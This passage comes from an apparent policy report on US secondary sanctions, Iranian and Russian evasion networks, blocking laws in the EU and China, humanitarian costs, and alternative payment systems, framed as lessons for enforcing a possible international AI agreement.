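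Together these companies account for only about 3% of the $1.8 billion. The rest of the case relies partly on information that FinCEN has not published, so outsiders cannot judge how many of the other 100 companies were Iranian fronts. It is also unclear how much the bank's staff knew. OFAC did not list Naba Alzaki until July 2026, a year after the payments that FinCEN described, so checking its name against the list would not have stopped those payments.

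FinCEN conceded that it lacked full insight into the branches' legitimate business and assumed that they had some. It called the suspicious activity "concerningly high" relative to the branches' roughly $6 billion in assets. But a bank's payments over two and a half years can add up to many times its assets, so the comparison does not show how much of the branches' business was suspicious. Section 311 requires only "reasonable grounds" for concern.

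The proposal would bar American banks from holding accounts for the branches, which had three such accounts, and require them to try to block payments that reached the branches through other foreign banks. It excluded Banque Misr's headquarters in Egypt and its operations in every other country, so Washington could threaten part of a major Egyptian bank without risking a banking crisis in a friendly country.

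Two days later the Egyptian and Emirati central banks announced that the branches were operating as usual, although the Emirati authorities also ordered a forensic review of past transactions (The National, *Banque Misr branches in Emirates 'conducting business as usual'*, 2026). On September 22, before the public comment period ended, Banque Misr announced a preliminary agreement to transfer the branches to the National Bank of Egypt. It presented the transfer as part of a review of its overseas operations (Ata, *Banque Misr's UAE branches are set to move*, 2026). Njiraini (2026), in *Egypt-UAE Banking Ties Tested by US Sanctions Threat*, attributed the sale to the American threat. The sale was still pending in mid-November, and the proposed rule had not taken effect as of November 23.

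As with Banco Delta Asia, a proposal alone pushed Banque Misr toward leaving a country where its branches had operated since 1972. It is less certain that the sale would also remove the Iranian customers. The proposed rule covers only branches that belong to Banque Misr, so selling them to another bank owned by the Egyptian state could take them outside the rule. The new owner would still have a strong reason to close the suspicious accounts, since FinCEN could easily write another rule.

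On December 2 FinCEN proposed another one, against the Emirati branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited. It estimated that the branches had processed more than $775 million since January 2024 for companies potentially in Iran's networks. The proposal again excluded the parent bank (Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting UAE Branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited* (2026)).

### The November 23 listings

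On the day FinCEN published its $14.7 billion estimate, OFAC listed more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and key staff. Some of the companies were in the UAE, Turkey and Hong Kong. Treasury Secretary Bessent called shadow banking "the last financial lifeline of a bankrupt regime".

An August action against exchange houses working for Iran's Shahr Bank was already OFAC's eighth of 2026 against shadow banking, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). A listing makes a front company nearly useless and may trap whatever money it holds. But its owners can replace it, and the new company's name will pass sanctions filters until investigators connect it to Iran.

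An exchange house is harder to replace than a front company because it depends on contracts with Iranian banks and on customers' trust, but it operates mostly in Iran, beyond the reach of American orders. The foreign banks are probably the most vulnerable part of the network, since each new front company needs a bank account and a bank with dollar business has much more to lose than a shell company. This may explain why the Treasury began to threaten Emirati branches as well as sanctioning their customers.

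### What evasion costs Iran

Evading sanctions forces Iran to sell its oil at a discount, pay intermediaries, and wait longer for its money. In recent years, traders have reported discounts from a few dollars to more than $10 a barrel. Fees and delays are much harder to observe, so the estimates in the table rely on assumptions about both. They also use Iran's 2024 exports of about 1.5 million barrels a day and a market price of $70 a barrel, which would bring in $38.3 billion a year without sanctions.

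| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Discount** | $5 a barrel: $2.7 billion | $10 a barrel: $5.5 billion |
| **Fees** | 3% of sales: $1.1 billion | 8% of sales: $2.6 billion |
| **Delay, at 10% annual interest** | 30 days: $0.3 billion | 90 days: $0.7 billion |
| **Total per year** | $4.1 billion | $8.8 billion |

On these assumptions, evasion costs Iran about 11% to 23% of its potential oil revenue. That is a heavy burden for a government that depends on oil, but losing the exports would be much worse. If exports had stayed at 500,000 barrels a day, roughly the level of late 2019, Iran would have lost another million barrels a day, worth about $26 billion a year. A violator of an AI agreement that bought chips through a similar network would face the fees and delays but not the oil discount, and it could probably bear them.

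The table leaves out bribes and theft, which can be very expensive. Iran cannot easily sue a front company that it pretends not to own. Babak Zanjani, a businessman who sold oil for the government during the first sanctions campaign, withheld more than $2 billion of the proceeds. An Iranian court sentenced him to death in 2016, but the authorities commuted the sentence after recovering assets from him.

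Evasion also depends on Iran's ability to export oil. Exchange houses can disguise the payments, but they could do little about the naval blockade of 2026.

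## Chinese and Turkish banks under threat over trade with Russia, 2023–2026

Most large banks had already stopped dealing with Iran when Washington threatened banks that served it. Russia was a far bigger customer. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned exports to Russia of machine tools, electronics and other goods useful to its arms industry. China, Turkey and others did not join the ban, and their banks handled payments for Russia's purchases. In December 2023 Washington threatened those banks with secondary sanctions.

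### Executive Order 14114

President Biden signed the order on December 22, 2023. The Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023) lists two kinds of business for which a foreign bank could lose its dollar access. One is a significant transaction for anyone OFAC has listed for working in Russia's technology, defense, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors. The other is a significant transaction, or any service, involving Russia's "military-industrial base", including the sale of goods the Treasury names. Without warning the bank first, the Treasury can close or restrict its correspondent accounts or freeze its American property.

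CISADA, the 2010 law on Iran, applied only to banks that knew what they were doing or should have known. The new order contains no such condition, and the law firm Gibson Dunn warned in *OFAC Creates New Russia-Related Secondary Sanctions Risks for Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024) that a bank could be liable for a payment it handled unwittingly. Suppose a Turkish firm sells bearings to a wholesaler in Moscow, which resells them to a tank factory. The seller's bank in Istanbul would be at risk even if it had never heard of the factory.

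At first, foreign banks could limit their risk by checking names. The order covered about 1,200 Russian people and companies, according to Koning (2024), and banks could still serve other Russians, even those under ordinary US sanctions. In June 2024, OFAC redefined the military-industrial base to include everyone it had blocked under its main Russia program. That list had more than 4,000 names, including Sberbank and VTB, Russia's two largest banks. A Chinese bank now had reason to worry even about a payment for shoes if the money came from a Sberbank account.

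### Payments refused and returned

Turkish banks reacted within weeks of the original order. They halted all Russian transactions for a month and stopped opening accounts for Russian customers, according to Koning's *The first round of U.S. secondary sanctions on Russia is working* (2024). Turkey's exports to Russia in January 2024 were 39% lower than a year earlier. According to a Reuters article carried by ThePrint, the threat also disrupted some Turkish payments for Russian crude oil, which the order did not explicitly target.

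Chinese banks had similar worries. The Moscow Times (2024) noted in May that almost anything from electronics to car parts could now count as a good with military uses. The banks checked Russian customers more closely, and payments took much longer.

The June expansion caused a second wave of refusals. OFAC also listed the Moscow Exchange and VTB's branch in Shanghai, which had been central to payments between the two countries. The Bank of China's Russian subsidiary, with assets of about $6.7 billion, stopped dealing with US-sanctioned Russian banks, according to The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024). It also stopped clearing yuan for the Moscow Exchange. The Russian branch of another Chinese state bank, ICBC, took over the clearing but relied on temporary US government licenses.

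Russian state-controlled media claimed that Chinese banks were returning about 80% of Russian payments in yuan by mid-2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks curb Russia transactions with eye on global financial markets*. Nobody outside the banks could check that figure. *Russia's weak spot* (2024), a study by Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, found that the number of failed payments was hard to estimate, but that payment problems had spread well beyond military goods. Importers of cars, clothing and Indian steel were among the worst affected. By late August, banks in the United Arab Emirates were rejecting payments for Chinese electronics if the final customer was Russian.

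The threat had much less effect on total trade. China's exports to Russia were more than 10% lower in March and April 2024 than a year earlier, but they soon recovered and were 10% higher by August. Turkey's exports to Russia were down about 20% over the first seven months of the year. Turkish banks depend heavily on foreign lenders, which may explain some of the difference. China also had more small banks that could take over the business.

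### Prices and quantities of controlled goods

Total trade includes much that Washington was not trying to stop. Trade in goods on the "common high priority" list is a better test. The list covers 50 types of goods that Western governments consider most useful to Russia's arms industry, such as integrated circuits, bearings and machine tools.

India is the clearest case. In 2023 it sold Russia one group of these goods, which includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras, at a rate of $1 million to $10 million a month. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) shows that sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July the deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association about the danger of financing such trade. Sales dropped about 95% from August to September,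 to $7 million. The August peak came after the letter, but firms may have been completing orders they had already agreed to.

Risinger and colleagues at the Kyiv School of Economics see India's drop as a sign of the threat's power, though they also give some weight to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade. Malaysia's sales of bearings and other mechanical and optical parts also fell, from $20 million in August 2024 to less than $1 million a month for most of 2025. These figures come from the exporting countries, which have an incentive to hide the trade. Some of it may have moved to places that publish no detailed data, such as the UAE.

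Pressure had much less effect on China, which supplied about three quarters of Russia's reported imports of high priority goods through October 2025. SCEEUS's *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures* reported that China sold Russia $1.9 billion of these goods in the first half of 2025. That was only about 7% less than in the first half of 2024.

Russia paid large markups on restricted goods from China and Turkey. Researchers at BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by an average of 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Turkish sellers charged Russia 25% to 55% more for sanctioned goods than for other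 exports.

Higher prices can hide a fall in the quantity traded. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reported that China's sales of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76% in dollars over the same three years, while the quantity fell by 13%. The average price therefore roughly doubled.

The comparison with other customers rules out a general rise in Chinese prices as the cause. It cannot separate the effect of the threat to banks from that of the export controls, because the study starts in 2021, before the controls. Chinese sellers could also charge more once their Western competitors had left. Part of the markup probably covers the cost and risk of getting paid, but the study does not show how much. A well-funded AI developer might accept a similar markup on chips if it could still get enough of them.

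### Small banks, payment agents and barter

Large Chinese banks had little to gain from defying Washington because Russia was a minor market for them. A staff paper for a US congressional commission, *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (Ayres and Tsering, 2025), found that these banks generally comply when the threat is credible. Much of the remaining business with Russia goes to institutions with so few links to the dollar system that sanctions would do them little harm.

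Bank of Kunlun had played this role in China's trade with Iran. Small banks near the border took it on in the Russian trade, but Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński found in September 2024 that they lacked the staff and money to replace the large ones. That may have changed by November 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that a little-known Chinese bank had become a hub for billions of dollars in hidden payments involving Russia and Iran, according to BlackSeaNews' *WSJ*.

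Many Russian importers instead pay through an agent, a company in a third country with no obvious link to Russia, much like Iran's front companies. The importer pays a commission and risks the agent disappearing with the money or a bank returning the payment.

Netting avoids sending money across the border. Iran's exchange houses do something similar when they match importers with exporters. A Russian factory that owes a Chinese toolmaker 10 million yuan can pay rubles to a Russian grain exporter, which then pays the toolmaker from its yuan account in China. The Chinese bank handles only a payment between two accounts in China. By 2024 Russian firms could use platforms that found them a partner with "clean" yuan, meaning money already in China that had not come through a Russian bank.

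Some firms avoided banks by paying in cash, gold or cryptocurrency. Ayres and Tsering noted that Chinese car dealers have accepted grain as payment from Russian customers. Barter is very hard for Washington to stop, but it works for only part of the trade because each side has to want what the other offers.

Other payments are hard to trace. In *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow*, Rowley and Baghdasaryan (2026) investigated money going to China through Sadovod, a vast clothing and appliance market in southeast Moscow, and through A7, the payments firm behind the stablecoin A7A5. A sales representative for Allchips, a Hong Kong chip dealer under US sanctions, told the New York Times in 2025 that the company accepted dollars and yuan through the Chinese payment app Alipay or by transfer to its account at VTB. Alipay's owner denied that Allchips was a customer.

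### The banks that were punished

Early in the campaign, a lawyer told the trade finance magazine GTR, in *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks*, that the real test was whether OFAC would start listing foreign banks. OFAC listed very few. In January 2025, more than a year after the order, it sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which it accused of helping a Russian state bank evade sanctions. In its last weeks, the Biden administration also listed nine Chinese companies involved in payments, but most were shell companies and small trading houses.

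A 2025 New York Times analysis, republished by Deccan Herald, found more than 6,000 people and companies on the US sanctions list for Russia. Fewer than 30 were large firms based outside Russia, and only five of those were financial. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told the newspaper that China's big banks were nearly "unsanctionable", for much the same reasons that later protected them in the Iran campaign.

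The European Union has listed more third-country banks, all of them small or regional. In July 2025 it banned European firms from dealing with two Chinese lenders near the Russian border, Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank. China retaliated against two Lithuanian banks the next month. The EU later added four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan, some for joining SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT, according to EUbusiness' *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*. In July 2026 it added four more in Mongolia, Kyrgyzstan and India, according to the law firm Arendt's *EU adopts 21st package of restrictive measures against Russia*.

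A European ban cuts a bank off from business with Europe but does not stop it from clearing dollars. A rural bank on the Russian border may do little business in euros or dollars. Adding it to the sanctions list can still warn larger banks nearby, and it may lose its accounts at Chinese banks that want to stay on good terms with Europe.

### How long the threat lasted

The threat of secondary sanctions did not hold down China's total trade with Russia for long. China's exports to Russia fell by 9% in the first half of 2025, but the drop came from vehicles, after Russia sharply raised its fees on imported cars. Other exports grew by 4%, according to BOFIT's *While China's car exports to Russia collapse, other exports continue to grow* (2025). In the first half of 2026, total exports rose by more than 20%, to $61 billion, according to BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly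 in the first half* (2026). Car sales more than doubled, and electrical equipment was up 32%.

Its effect on banks lasted much longer. By 2024 the yuan accounted for nearly half of Russia's foreign trade payments, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Meduza's *Russia's plan to replace the dollar with the yuan failed* (2026). By November 2026 the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had fallen to 22%, half its mid-2024 peak, and Russian companies received 69% of their export revenue from Asia in rubles, according to Charter'97's summary of the same report, *Bloomberg* (2026). Bloomberg attributed the change to Chinese banks' fear of sanctions. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, complained that intermediary banks often rejected payments without a detailed explanation (Ma, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*,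 2026).

Large banks probably stayed cautious because the market they had given up was small and Washington never withdrew the order. They had no strong reason to return, and they did not need to see another large bank punished to stay away. Russian importers and Chinese manufacturers had much more to lose, and within months they were finding other ways to pay.

The threat worked best in its first months and where the buyer had few alternatives. If a violator of an AI agreement needed chips by a certain date, it might lose valuable time while its suppliers looked for a bank willing to handle the payments. If it had a year or two to build a payment network first, the same threat would probably make the chips more expensive but not stop it from getting them.

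## Blocking laws in Europe and China and the dispute over legitimacy

Chinese and Turkish banks turned away Russian customers even though their own governments had refused to join the sanctions on Russia. A government can try to prevent this with a blocking law, which forbids companies from obeying another state's sanctions. The European Union and China both have one. Such a law works only if its penalty outweighs the risk of losing dollar access. Europe's penalty was far too small to do so, and China has so far avoided forcing its largest banks to choose between obeying its law and keeping their dollar access.

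### The EU statute and the companies that left Iran

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996, after Congress passed laws penalizing foreign companies over certain investments in Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute bars EU companies from complying with the American laws it lists, either actively or by deliberate omission. A company that loses money because of those laws can sue whoever caused the loss, and one that would suffer serious damage by not complying can ask the European Commission for permission to comply. The EU and the United States settled their dispute in 1998, mainly through American waivers, so few companies had to test the statute.

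When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, the EU added the restored US sanctions to the list of foreign laws covered by its blocking statute. The change took effect on August 7, 2018, the day the first of those sanctions returned. European companies left Iran anyway. *Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert, 2020) mentions Renault's and Citroën's joint venture investments, a Scania bus factory and a Siemens technology agreement among the business lost.

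The EU lets its member states set the penalties for violating its blocking statute, and Germany's maximum is €500,000. Suppose a German manufacturer has American business worth €1 billion and earns almost nothing in Iran. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine for leaving Iran, it would do better to leave unless it thought the chance of losing its American business was below 0.05%. It could probably avoid the fine too, by saying it left for commercial reasons. The right to sue for losses caused by the sanctions was not much help, because the US government caused most of them and has immunity in European courts.

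In 2018 the European Commission cleared the way for the European Investment Bank, which EU member states own, to finance projects in Iran. But the bank declined because it borrows heavily on international markets, including in dollars, and feared losing access to them.

The EU's highest court gave the blocking statute some force in December 2021. Telekom Deutschland had ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Iran's Bank Melli, which were worth about €2,000 a month. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The court held that the statute applied even though no American official had ordered Telekom to act. If the evidence suggested that a company was obeying US sanctions, the company had to prove that it had another reason for ending the contract. But the court also told German judges to consider whether keeping the customer would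 cause Telekom disproportionate losses, and whether it had asked for permission to comply with the sanctions. The companies that the statute most needs to influence, those with a lot to lose in America, therefore have a possible defense.

### INSTEX and its single transaction

France, Germany and Britain registered INSTEX in Paris in January 2019. It was meant to match payments much as Iran's exchange houses do, but openly and with a partner company in Iran. For example, an Italian importer of Iranian pistachios would pay a German company that had sold medical equipment to an Iranian hospital, and the hospital would pay the pistachio exporter in rials.

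INSTEX's design had a serious weakness because it required Europe to buy about as much from Iran as it sold, and Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil. In 2019 the EU imported less than €1 billion of goods from Iran and exported more than €4 billion. INSTEX also limited itself at first to food, medicine and medical equipment, which American sanctions already exempted. The US Treasury nevertheless warned INSTEX's president in May 2019 that the company and anyone associated with it could lose access to the American financial system.

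INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, for about €500,000 of German medical goods. Several more European governments became shareholders, but in March 2023 the shareholders decided to close it, blaming Iran for repeatedly blocking transactions for political reasons. Iran had complained for years that the Europeans would not use INSTEX to buy its oil. Both complaints seem fair, since Iran did obstruct the channel but also had little to gain from one that excluded its main export.

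### China's first blocking order

China's commerce ministry issued its own blocking rules in January 2021 but did not use them for five years. Meanwhile, Beijing criticized unilateral sanctions but quietly let its largest companies comply with them, according to Bloomberg's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026). On May 2, 2026, eight days after OFAC listed the Hengli refinery, the ministry issued its first order, which covers Hengli and four other refineries that OFAC had listed since March 2025. Erica Downs of Columbia University told Howe and Chen (2026) that Hengli is the kind of large, modern plant where Beijing wants to concentrate refining, which is probably why Beijing felt compelled to act.

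The order bars everyone it covers from recognizing, enforcing or complying with the sanctions on the five companies, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. It binds Chinese people and companies, foreigners in China, and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). For example, a Chinese bank that has promised to pay one of Hengli's suppliers in yuan may not back out merely because Hengli is on OFAC's list. The order does not protect ships or ports that OFAC listed under the same programs. It also seems not to cover primary sanctions, so a bank in New York can still refuse a payment to Hengli.

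China's Ministry of Commerce sets out the penalties in its *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021). The ministry can warn a company, order it to correct its conduct, or impose a fine, though the rules don't specify an amount. A Chinese company that loses money because someone obeyed the sanctions can sue for compensation. But anyone ordered not to comply with the sanctions can apply for an exemption, and the ministry must decide within 30 days. Unlike the EU statute, the rules also say that the government "may provide necessary support" to companies that suffer heavy losses by defying foreign sanctions.

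Lawyers disagree about how far the order reaches outside China. Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) suggests that it might cover a Singaporean bank that refuses to honor a letter of credit involving Hengli, or a European insurer that refuses coverage. Debevoise reads the order as addressed to people and companies in China, though Chinese companies could use it as a basis for suing foreign ones. The government could have used broader regulations, issued in April 2026, that let it put foreign companies on a "malicious entity" list, freeze their assets in China and restrict their trade. Debevoise sees its choice of the 2021 rules instead as a sign of restraint.

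China's 2021 blocking rules do not apply to extraterritorial measures "provided for in treaties or international agreements to which China is a party". The ministry therefore could not use them to block sanctions on a violator's banks if China had joined an AI agreement that let members impose those sanctions, but it could if China had stayed out.

### How banks and insurers responded

Chinese banks received conflicting instructions. Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*, citing unnamed sources, reports that just before the order, the banks' regulator verbally told the largest banks to pause new yuan loans to the five refineries but not to call in existing ones. The regulator did not comment on the report. The law firm Shin & Kim considers the distinction between new and existing loans deliberate. New loans are more likely to count as the "significant"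 transactions that OFAC punishes, so pausing them protected the banks' dollar accounts, while leaving existing loans in place let Beijing avoid appearing to give in.

Industry sources told S&P Global that any Chinese bank with international business would probably keep avoiding Iran-related transactions. One refiner pointed out that such a bank could apply for an exemption. Another said that the small local banks that usually handle Iranian oil payments charge high fees. Despite the order, Hengli's Singapore trading arm, with about 100 employees, was set to close that month.

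Less is known about what insurers have done. Zhao Deming, a lawyer at Global Law Office, reads the order as a warning to banks, insurers and shippers not to refuse business they could have carried out. In CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), he adds that ending a contract that sanctions have made impossible to perform would not normally violate the order. An insurer may therefore be safe if it cannot pay a claim because no bank will transfer the money, but may violate the order if it refuses a policy out of caution.

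None of the law firms that reviewed the order between May and August 2026 reported a fine under it. Private lawsuits under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 have had more effect. In one case, a Singaporean shipping company refused to deliver electronics to Panama and shipped them back to Shanghai because a foreign government had sanctioned the Hong Kong company sending them. A Shanghai court ruled that fear of secondary sanctions did not excuse this breach of contract. Pinsent Masons' *When sanctions collide* reports that China's highest court has added the ruling to a database that guides lower courts.

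In February and March 2026, Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two US banks over about $40 million in payments that never arrived. Haiyue had sent the money through the banks to a Hong Kong company in 2023. OFAC listed that company in February 2024 as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the banks later told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or passed it to OFAC. Both cases were pending in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

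A Chinese court can seize assets in China, so foreign banks with large operations there have to take these cases seriously. But Beijing decides whether to enforce the order against China's own state banks. It has much more control over them than the EU had over Telekom or Total, yet it advised them to be cautious. It apparently thought keeping their dollar access was more important than making them defy Washington over five refineries. It might decide differently if the customer were one of China's leading AI developers.

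### The argument over jurisdiction

China's commerce ministry says the sanctions on the refineries are illegal because they restrict normal trade with another country and lack UN authorization. The EU statute also treats the American laws it blocks as contrary to international law. In general, a state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens do, but it needs a real connection to regulate foreigners abroad.

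Ruys and Ryngaert argue that the legality of secondary sanctions depends on the type of penalty. They consider restrictions on access, such as closing a foreign bank's correspondent accounts, presumptively lawful unless a trade or investment treaty promises that access. International law generally gives a foreign bank no right to an account in New York, and states may likewise close their ports to ships that fished illegally on the high seas.

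They are more skeptical of fines and criminal charges against foreign companies whose only link to the United States is a dollar payment, and they agree with critics that this link is too weak. They find the Treasury's threat to cut off a Chinese bank easier to defend than the BNP Paribas penalty, although the threat might do far more damage.

Critics object that this makes legality depend on form. Losing dollar access can be worse for a bank than a fine, and Washington uses the threat to control trade that other governments allow. They argue that this violates the principle of non-intervention, which protects a state's freedom to set its own policies. The principle is vague, however, and the International Court of Justice declined in 1986 to find that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua had breached it. That case concerned a primary embargo, so it does not settle whether a state may press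 third countries to join one.

The EU and China, which criticize American secondary sanctions, have adopted similar methods. The EU now bans its companies from dealing with some Chinese and Central Asian banks because of those banks' business with Russia. It says this differs from American practice because the bans bind only Europeans, but Washington can say much the same when it orders banks in New York to close foreign banks' accounts. China's April 2026 regulations arguably apply to conduct outside China.

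An agreement among states would partly answer the objection that sanctions violate sovereignty. Members that had consented to sanctions as a penalty could hardly raise it, though states that had never joined still could.

### Votes at the United Nations

Most governments say they oppose unilateral sanctions. The UN General Assembly regularly passes resolutions condemning "unilateral coercive measures", usually with 120 to 130 votes in favor and about 50 against, mostly from Western countries. Resolutions against the American embargo of Cuba pass by much larger margins. In 2024 the vote was 187 to 2, with only the United States and Israel opposed. In October 2025, after American lobbying, it was 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions.

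These resolutions are not binding. They could help create a rule of customary law if states generally behaved as though sanctions were forbidden, but the governments that impose the most sanctions vote against the resolutions and keep imposing sanctions. Russia and China vote for the resolutions but also impose sanctions. The legal scholar Alexandra Hofer, whom Ruys and Ryngaert cite, concludes that the resolutions have not created a new rule. They are better evidence of how little political support Washington would have if it acted alone against a violator of an AI agreement.

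### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

European governments have long accepted some American sanctions they disliked, but the sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague target an institution those governments helped create and fund. The United States sanctioned two court officials in 2020 over an investigation in Afghanistan, and President Biden lifted those sanctions in 2021. After the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024, President Trump declared an emergency under IEEPA in February 2025. By the end of that year, the United States had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors.

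The United States argues that the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over American or Israeli citizens because neither country has joined it. The court replies that it may prosecute crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality, and it counts Afghanistan and Palestine as members.

The sanctions affected the judges' lives in Europe. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts, that Expedia had canceled his booking at a hotel in France, and that some European banks had refused him service. He asked the EU to use its blocking statute, but by the end of 2025 the Commission had not added the sanctions on the ICC to the statute's list, despite requests from the European Parliament and some member states.

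An AI agreement would probably need its own inspectors and officials. If they reached a finding that the US government disliked, an American president could use the same law against them, and they would need banks willing to keep serving them.

### The growth of the lists and the Treasury's review

The United States had 912 sanctions designations in 2000 and 9,421 in 2021, according to the Treasury's October 2021 review. In 2022 and 2023 it added more than three times as many names a year as it had a decade earlier, according to Peter Harrell's Brookings brief. By then the Treasury was running 38 sanctions programs.

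In its 2021 review, the Treasury called sanctions effective but recommended using them with more discipline by setting a clear objective for each program, working with allies where possible, and trying to limit harm to civilians and American businesses. It also warned that some adversaries and allies were already reducing their use of the dollar. The sanctions lists kept growing, mainly because Russia invaded Ukraine four months later. The Trump administration has since sanctioned ICC judges without allied support.

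Overuse can also make the threat less effective. Compliance staff have to check more names, and governments that might have accepted one set of sanctions grow tired of repeated ones. Harrell, who defends sanctions, thinks American officials expect too much from them. But he argues for more secondary sanctions, because primary sanctions alone encourage companies to move their payments outside the American system.

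### Deaths and shortages under sanctions

Even when sanctions exempt food and medicine, a hospital needs a company willing to sell to it and a bank willing to process the payment. Human Rights Watch's *Maximum Pressure* (2019) describes Iranian patients with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear, who relied on special dressings from the Swedish company Mölnlycke. After the United States reimposed sanctions, Mölnlycke stopped doing business with Iran, even where exemptions applied.

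The largest estimate of deaths linked to sanctions comes from a 2025 study by Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot in *The Lancet Global Health*. They compared death rates by age group in years with and without sanctions, across 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. Unilateral sanctions were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (95% confidence interval roughly 368,000 to 761,000), similar to the toll of armed conflict. Death rates among children under five were 8.4% higher under these sanctions. The association was strongest for American and economic sanctions, and the researchers found no clear effect for UN sanctions.

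Deaths from sanctions are hard to measure, mainly because governments impose sanctions on countries already suffering from war, repression or economic collapse, which also kill people. The researchers used several statistical methods, including checks on whether death rates were already rising before the sanctions, but no such method can fully separate the effects of a sanction from those of the crisis that prompted it. Weisbrot has faced this objection before. In 2019 he and Jeffrey Sachs linked sanctions on Venezuela to more than 40,000 deaths, and Bahar and colleagues at Brookings replied that living conditions there had been deteriorating sharply before the main financial sanctions began.

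*Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) found a different pattern. It matched sanctioned countries with similar unsanctioned ones and estimated that UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years and American sanctions by 0.4 to 0.5 years. Both studies associate American sanctions with early deaths, but their findings on UN sanctions differ, which suggests that the results depend heavily on method and sample.

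The exact Lancet estimate deserves caution, because bad data on sanctions have misled people before. A 1999 survey in Iraq seemed to show that child deaths had more than doubled under UN sanctions, and campaigners often cited 500,000 dead children. Later surveys found no such rise, and Dyson and Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the results. Broad sanctions still very likely kill people, because they reduce incomes and imports in countries where many people are already poor.

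### The case for sanctions

Defenders of sanctions usually compare them with war. Harrell cites estimates that the Iraq war cost the United States about $3 trillion and the war in Afghanistan $2.3 trillion, while sanctions cost the American economy very little. He reports that studies typically find a success rate of around 40%, which he considers quite good for foreign policy. One study of 170 cases found that sanctions with modest goals succeeded about half the time. Even fairly harmful sanctions may save many lives if the alternative is an invasion.

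The comparison is weaker when war was never likely, or when sanctions fail to prevent it. The United States had sanctioned Iran for decades before bombing it in 2025 and again in 2026. But doing nothing can also lead to deaths, and a government may reasonably try sanctions first even if they fail more often than they succeed.

Defenders also point out that well-designed sanctions can spare civilians. In December 2022 the Treasury issued broad licenses for humanitarian work across many of its sanctions programs, after the UN Security Council adopted a similar exemption for its own asset freezes. These licenses reduce banks' legal risk, but banks may still overcomply. A sanctioned government also chooses how to spend the money it has left. When Iran funds armed groups abroad while its hospitals lack medicine, its leaders share the blame for the shortages.

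Finally, defenders of secondary sanctions say that a country may decide who uses its banks, and need not provide accounts to a foreign bank that helps pay for a weapons program. Without secondary sanctions, companies from other countries could take over the business that American companies had to abandon. Ruys and Ryngaert acknowledge that secondary sanctions can benefit third countries that share a goal such as nuclear disarmament but whose own companies would rather keep trading. That argument could apply to an AI agreement if most countries feared the AI development it banned more than they resented American pressure.

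## Payment systems outside the dollar, from CIPS to the BRICS plans

A bank that obeys China's blocking order puts its dollar accounts at risk. China and Russia have also tried to make those accounts less necessary by building payment systems that bypass American banks. China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is by far the largest. Russia has a messaging system called SPFS, several central banks in Asia and the Gulf have shared a digital currency platform called mBridge, and the BRICS group of emerging economies has announced joint projects.

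### CIPS

The People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, launched CIPS in October 2015 to clear and settle cross-border payments in yuan. A company in Shanghai operates it. Banks that are direct participants hold accounts in the system and use them to pay each other. According to GMT8 Press (2025), each may have only one account, cannot overdraw it and must empty it by the end of the day. An indirect participant has no account and pays through a direct participant, much as thousands of foreign banks reach New York's CHIPS system through one of its 42 members.

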